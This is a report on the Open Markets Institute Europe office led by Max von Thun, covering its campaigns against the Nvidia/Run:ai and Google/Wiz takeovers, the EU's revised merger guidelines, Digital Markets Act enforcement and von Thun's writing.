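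## Campaigning in Brussels and writing for the press

Von Thun's office aims much of its campaigning at the European Commission. It submits evidence on planned takeovers, comments on draft rules and organises joint letters with other groups. Von Thun usually speaks for the office on enforcement and policy. Claire Lavin, its research fellow, spoke for it on Nvidia's takeover of Run:ai and Google's takeover of Wiz, both of which the office asked the Commission to investigate in depth.

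### Two takeovers

#### Nvidia and Run:ai

Run:ai is an Israeli start-up whose software distributes work across large groups of GPUs. If a laboratory owns 1,000 of these chips and 300 are idle, the software can assign those 300 to a waiting team.

On 10 December 2024, OMI and eight other civil society organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the free-expression group Article 19, asked the Commission for a full investigation. Their submission, *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 88 percent and described two ways the deal could protect it. Nvidia could stop Run:ai's software from working with chips from rivals such as AMD and Intel. It could also sell the software and the chips as a package, as it already did with CUDA, a programmers' toolkit that works only with Nvidia chips. Nvidia had said Run:ai's software would be open source, but the coalition warned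 that the company could restrict access later.

Ten days later the Commission approved the deal without conditions. In its announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, it agreed that Nvidia was probably dominant in GPUs for data centres but found that the deal would not harm competition. Widely used tools keep Nvidia's chips compatible with competing software, and Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. Run:ai had no significant market position, and customers could buy similar software elsewhere or write their own.

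This answers the worry about rival chips well, since AMD loses little if one small supplier stops supporting it. It is less convincing on bundling, which the announcement does not mention. A small software company can grow quickly once the dominant chipmaker includes its product with every order. Customers would still have alternatives, but many might stop paying for them. In the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, Lavin called the approval a missed opportunity.

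The coalition also wrote late. The Commission generally has 25 working days for a first review, and only eight were left.

Run:ai's revenue was too small to require an EU review, and the Commission examined Nvidia's purchase of the company only because Italy referred it. In January 2025 Nvidia asked an EU court to annul the Commission's decision to accept the referral, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025). The court scheduled a two-day hearing for March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026). If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to review purchases of promising start-ups with little revenue.

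#### Google and Wiz

Wiz's software looks for security weaknesses in its customers' cloud systems, whether they rent servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google agreed to buy the company for $32 billion, its largest acquisition. OMI, Article 19, the Balanced Economy Project and SOMO, a group that investigates multinationals, asked the European Commission for an in-depth review, according to OMI's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Google’s Wiz Acquisition*. SOMO's *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security* lists a fifth partner, the anti-monopoly group Rebalance Now.

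The groups feared what they called "soft degradation", in which Wiz would give Amazon's cloud customers worse service without cutting them off. For example, if Wiz found a new kind of attack, it could protect Google's cloud customers two weeks before Amazon's. A bank choosing a cloud provider would then have a reason to prefer Google. The groups also thought Google might bundle Wiz with its other services and exploit Wiz's data. Jennings, Lavin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Google’s Wiz Deal Could Become a Trojan Horse in Europe’s Cloud*, urging the Commission to block the deal if an investigation confirmed the harm.

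The European Commission cleared Google's acquisition of Wiz without conditions on 10 February 2026, the last day of the first review. According to the Commission's *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026), Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure, and customers could switch to several credible competitors if Google bundled Wiz or stopped it from working with other clouds. The Commission also said that the data Google would gain was not commercially sensitive and that other security companies could generally get it too.

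In *European Civil Society Organisations Condemn Clearance of Google's Acquisition of Wiz*, OMI and its partners replied that the Commission had looked too narrowly at market shares and prices. They argued that competition from Amazon and Microsoft would not stop Google from strengthening its position and making it harder for smaller cloud providers to enter the market. The Commission's reasoning has another gap, because customers can switch only if they notice that a product has got worse, and soft degradation would be hard to notice. The Commission had better evidence on the data, though, because it had questioned customers and rival suppliers. Google completed the purchase on 11 March (Google, 2026).

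### The new merger guidelines

In both cases the Commission needed evidence that the deal would harm competition, however powerful the buyer already was. Von Thun wants to reverse this burden of proof for the largest companies, and the Commission's review of its merger guidelines gave him a chance to argue for the change. The guidelines explain how officials judge takeovers. They are not formally binding, but officials follow them closely.

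In *The EU Must Revise Its Merger Guidelines To Strengthen Innovation*, von Thun and Lavin (2025) proposed banning takeovers by the most powerful firms unless the buyer could show that the benefits outweighed the harm. They would ban all takeovers by a smaller group of "super-dominant" firms.

Under the first rule, Nvidia would have had to justify buying Run:ai. It might have succeeded, since Run:ai's competitors supported Nvidia's position on compatibility. If the Commission had classed Nvidia as super-dominant, that evidence would not have mattered. The first rule is easier to defend because it allows harmless deals.

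#### What von Thun and Lavin liked and disliked

The Commission published draft merger guidelines in May 2026. In *The EU's Merger Guidelines Risk Undermining Their Own Progress*, von Thun and Lavin welcomed the draft's attention to harms other than higher prices, including damage to supply chains, the media, democracy and workers. If a town's only two hospitals merge, for instance, nurses have no other local hospital to work for, and their pay may fall even if patients' bills stay the same.

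They also liked the idea of "entrenchment", which covers deals that make a powerful firm's position harder to challenge. The coalition had made much the same allegation about the Run:ai deal.

They objected mainly to how the draft treated efficiencies, the savings or improvements that companies expect from a merger. The old guidelines already let companies cite these in their defence. The draft added "dynamic efficiencies", future gains that would come from the merged firm being more able or willing to invest and innovate.

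Suppose two train makers want to merge. They say that closing a duplicate warehouse will save €10 million a year, which officials can check against the lease. They also say the merged company will spend an extra €500 million on new trains over ten years. Officials can't check that, and if the merged company never spends the money, the competing company will already be gone.

In the Open Markets Institute's *‘Magic Words’ Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines*, von Thun warned that "efficiency" and "scale" could become "magic words that dominant firms can whisper" to win approval for mergers. The institute wanted the Commission to delete dynamic efficiencies from the guidelines and require dominant buyers to prove that their deals were harmless. It also wanted to exclude those buyers from a proposed "innovation shield", which would make some purchases of start-ups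 and research projects easier.

*Somewhere Over the Rainbow*, an academic assessment of the draft, makes nearly the opposite complaint, calling it "a welcome but incomplete correction" that still gives too little attention to what companies can gain by reorganising production together. Some of those gains take years, so a rule that counted only what officials can verify today would stop some good mergers. But von Thun and Lavin have a practical point that dominant firms would use the looser rule. These firms can pay for the most elaborate forecasts, which a small number of officials must then spend time checking.

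#### Draghi's case for larger companies

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness in 2024. According to B.T.'s Danish news article *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026), the report found that Europe lacks large companies strong enough to compete with American and Chinese ones.

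Size helps most where a product costs a lot to develop. If a new network technology costs €1 billion, a company with 10 million customers must recover €100 from each, while one with 50 million needs only €20. Merging is a quick way to get more customers, and it may leave more money for the next technology.

This view has powerful supporters. When the draft came out, von der Leyen spoke of building an environment for "Europe's next champions" (Chambers, *Draft merger guidelines out*). In June 2026 the heads of Airbus, ASML, SAP, Siemens and other companies formed a lobby group that wants the EU to rethink its merger rules (Stan, 2026, *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen*). Von Thun and Lavin blamed the draft's language about scale on lobbying by large European firms. The new group formed too late to have influenced the draft, but its members may have lobbied separately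 before then.

Von Thun had answered Draghi in his 2024 article for ProMarket, a few months before the report appeared. Draghi's public comments already pointed towards consolidation, as did those of Emmanuel Macron and Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister. Von Thun wrote that the United States had tried consolidation with poor results.

On the defence industry, von Thun cited a US Department of Defense report which found that extreme consolidation had weakened national security, raised costs and reduced innovation. Boeing merged with its only domestic competitor, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997 and later had repeated safety problems. In telecoms, American companies charged more than European ones, made higher profits and invested proportionately less. He thought this had worsened since T-Mobile and Sprint merged in 2020, leaving three operators instead of four.

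The Department of Defense is a good source because it buys the weapons and pays for any lack of competition. Boeing's safety problems are weaker evidence, since they came long after the merger and could have several causes. The telecoms comparison is closer to what European politicians propose, but incomes and distances also differ between the two markets, so mergers may explain only part of the gap.

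In *Europe needs competition, not national champions*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Baer and Malamud (2024) cited both of von Thun's examples and added European evidence from a Commission survey of 398 firms, 80 percent of which said that competition among their EU suppliers mattered for their success in export markets. This is a reason not to let suppliers merge freely, but it isn't evidence on whether the exporters themselves would do better if they were larger.

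Von Thun and Lavin also argue that merger control can't be keeping European companies small. The Commission blocked only nine of the 2,833 mergers it handled between 2015 and 2024. One was the 2019 merger of Siemens' and Alstom's rail businesses, which the French and German governments wanted. Siemens' rail business then grew strongly on its own, and the Chinese competition that both governments feared has not yet arrived.

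The figure of nine understates the effect of the rules, because companies drop some deals before a decision and never attempt others. Nvidia, for example, gave up its purchase of the chip designer Arm under pressure from regulators. Even so, a few dozen missing mergers seem unlikely to explain Europe's shortage of large technology companies.

Von Thun would rather help companies grow by removing barriers between EU countries. In his newsletter, he cites an IMF estimate that these barriers amount to tariffs of 44 percent on goods and 110 percent on services. At that rate, €100 of services from a German company would in effect cost a Spanish customer €210. Lowering the barriers would let companies find more customers without buying their competitors. Von Thun and Lavin admit that this would be much harder, politically and technically, than rewriting guidelines.

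#### The final text

The Commission adopted the new guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they will apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. They seem to go against von Thun on efficiencies, since long-term gains from innovation and investment will carry more weight, according to B.T. The Commission also kept the innovation shield for deals it considers unproblematic, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). Neither outlet mentions a presumption against dominant buyers, which was OMI's main request.

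The guidelines include some of what von Thun wanted. They list resilience and sustainability as possible factors and, for the first time, cover "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival's unfinished product to shut it down. The Commission can still block deals that would harm competition.

### Enforcing the Digital Markets Act

Von Thun's office has also pressed the Commission to enforce the Digital Markets Act (DMA) more forcefully. In spring 2026 it led more than 30 organisations and individuals in a letter to von der Leyen about Google, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’*. The German newspaper Handelsblatt had reported that Commission officials found Google had breached the DMA by favouring its own services in search results and by limiting app developers' freedom to point users to offers outside its app store.

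The newspaper reported that the Commission had planned a fine of several billion euros for March, but that von der Leyen had personally postponed it. The signatories asked her to let the fine go ahead and to confirm publicly that politics would not interfere. Their case depended on the newspaper's sources, which they acknowledged by calling the delay dangerous "if confirmed".

The Open Markets Institute was more positive about orders to Google on Android phones and search data. It argued that without the orders, the 60 percent of Europeans with an Android device would have Google's Gemini as their only system-level AI assistant.

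#### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

The dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp is similar, but the Commission pursued it under ordinary competition law, not the DMA. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, barred other AI companies from offering their assistants through its service for businesses while building its own assistant into the app. People who wanted to use a start-up's assistant, even a better one, would have to leave the app where they already talk to their friends.

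The Commission opened an investigation. A week later it opened another into Google's use of other people's content for AI, including YouTube videos. Von Thun issued a statement on the Google case in an OMI release whose title, *The European Commission Launches Aggressive Enforcement Actions to Protect AI Competition*, shows that the institute was pleased.

The Commission later reached a preliminary finding that Meta may have abused a dominant position. It said it intended to impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply while a case continues, which could force Meta to open WhatsApp to other assistants. Von Thun's usual complaint is that competition cases end too late, because users form habits quickly and a start-up may not survive several years without access to them. Interim measures would address this. Von Thun responded with another statement. The institute's list of publications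 does not record a later order against Meta.

### From Biden to Trump

Von Thun thinks American politics affects how boldly the Commission acts. Shortly before the November 2024 US election, he told Wired that the EU had found an ally in the Biden administration (*Europe's Big Tech Hawks Brace for a Post-Biden Future*). Under Trump's first administration, and even under Obama, European officials had feared a backlash if they "went too far". Once American authorities were trying to break up technology companies, he said, the EU felt it could do the same.

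In a 2024 ProMarket article, von Thun called for the European Commission to coordinate its departments in a similar way to Biden's officials, who used trade policy and government purchasing as well as competition law against concentrated power.

By September 2025 he and Lavin were writing that the American government was "quickly dropping its commitment to anti-monopoly enforcement". They noted that it had dismissed dissenting officials and approved Hewlett Packard's merger with Juniper, and said Europe could now lead. In 2026 von Thun argued that Europe was instead giving in to American pressure and weakening its enforcement of competition law, the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content and design on online platforms. He said this made Europe's citizens and start-ups more vulnerable.

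The reported delay to Google's fine is the best evidence for this. The Trump administration had threatened tariffs and sanctions over the EU's digital laws, which gave von der Leyen a motive for the delay. But the Commission also acted against Meta, investigated Google over AI and provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design may break EU law. By September 2026 it had brought Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the DMA.

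The merger cases don't fully support the charge either. The Commission approved the Run:ai deal in December 2024, while Biden was still president. It was already reluctant to stop American technology companies from buying others before the pressure von Thun describes. American pressure may have affected large fines more than the rest of the Commission's work.

### Articles, interviews and The Nexus

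Von Thun writes most often about competition policy for ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's business school. Its readers include many economists and competition lawyers, some of whom defend the consumer welfare standard that he opposes. He has written four articles for it, two with Lavin. In *The EU’s Next Competition Commissioner Must Set Out Her Vision for Change*, he set out questions for Teresa Ribera, who was about to take over competition policy at the Commission.

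Von Thun covered the same handover for the Financial Times, which reaches executives and investors as well as officials. In *Europe must not tie its hands in the fight against corporate power*, he credited Ribera's predecessor, Margrethe Vestager, with "putting competition enforcement back on the map", but thought she should have gone further.

*Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle*, which von Thun wrote with Marietje Schaake, appeared in Social Europe, a site for political and economic debate. Trade union institutes and the European Parliament's centre-left group advertise there, so its readers probably already worry about corporate power. Schaake and von Thun blamed Trump, large technology companies and Europe's own "flawed competitiveness obsession" for putting Europe's technological future at risk.

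Others wrote some of the coverage of his office's work. The Wired article quotes him in an interview, though OMI's website presents it in much the same format as the article he wrote for the Financial Times. Lavin and three people from partner groups wrote the Tech Policy Press article on Wiz.

#### The Nexus

On 27 August 2026 von Thun launched The Nexus, OMI Europe's newsletter. His opening post argues that Europe depends dangerously on a few foreign companies and states, especially the United States and China, which can use that dependence to pressure it. His examples include China's limits on exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics need, and Elon Musk's use of X to influence politics in Germany, Spain and Britain. He also sees a threat within Europe in the French billionaire Vincent Bolloré's use of his media companies to promote a political agenda.

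Von Thun traces these problems to one root cause, the concentration of power in a few people and companies, increasingly in alliance with governments. He writes that European leaders accepted this concentration for decades because they valued efficiency and low prices above sovereignty, resilience and democracy. They now recognise the danger, but some of their solutions could make it worse.

The argument works well for Musk and Bolloré, whose influence comes directly from what they own, but less well for Europe's weak economy. The same post also attributes that weakness to barriers between EU countries. Those barriers come largely from national governments and their different rules, so breaking up every large technology company would not remove them.
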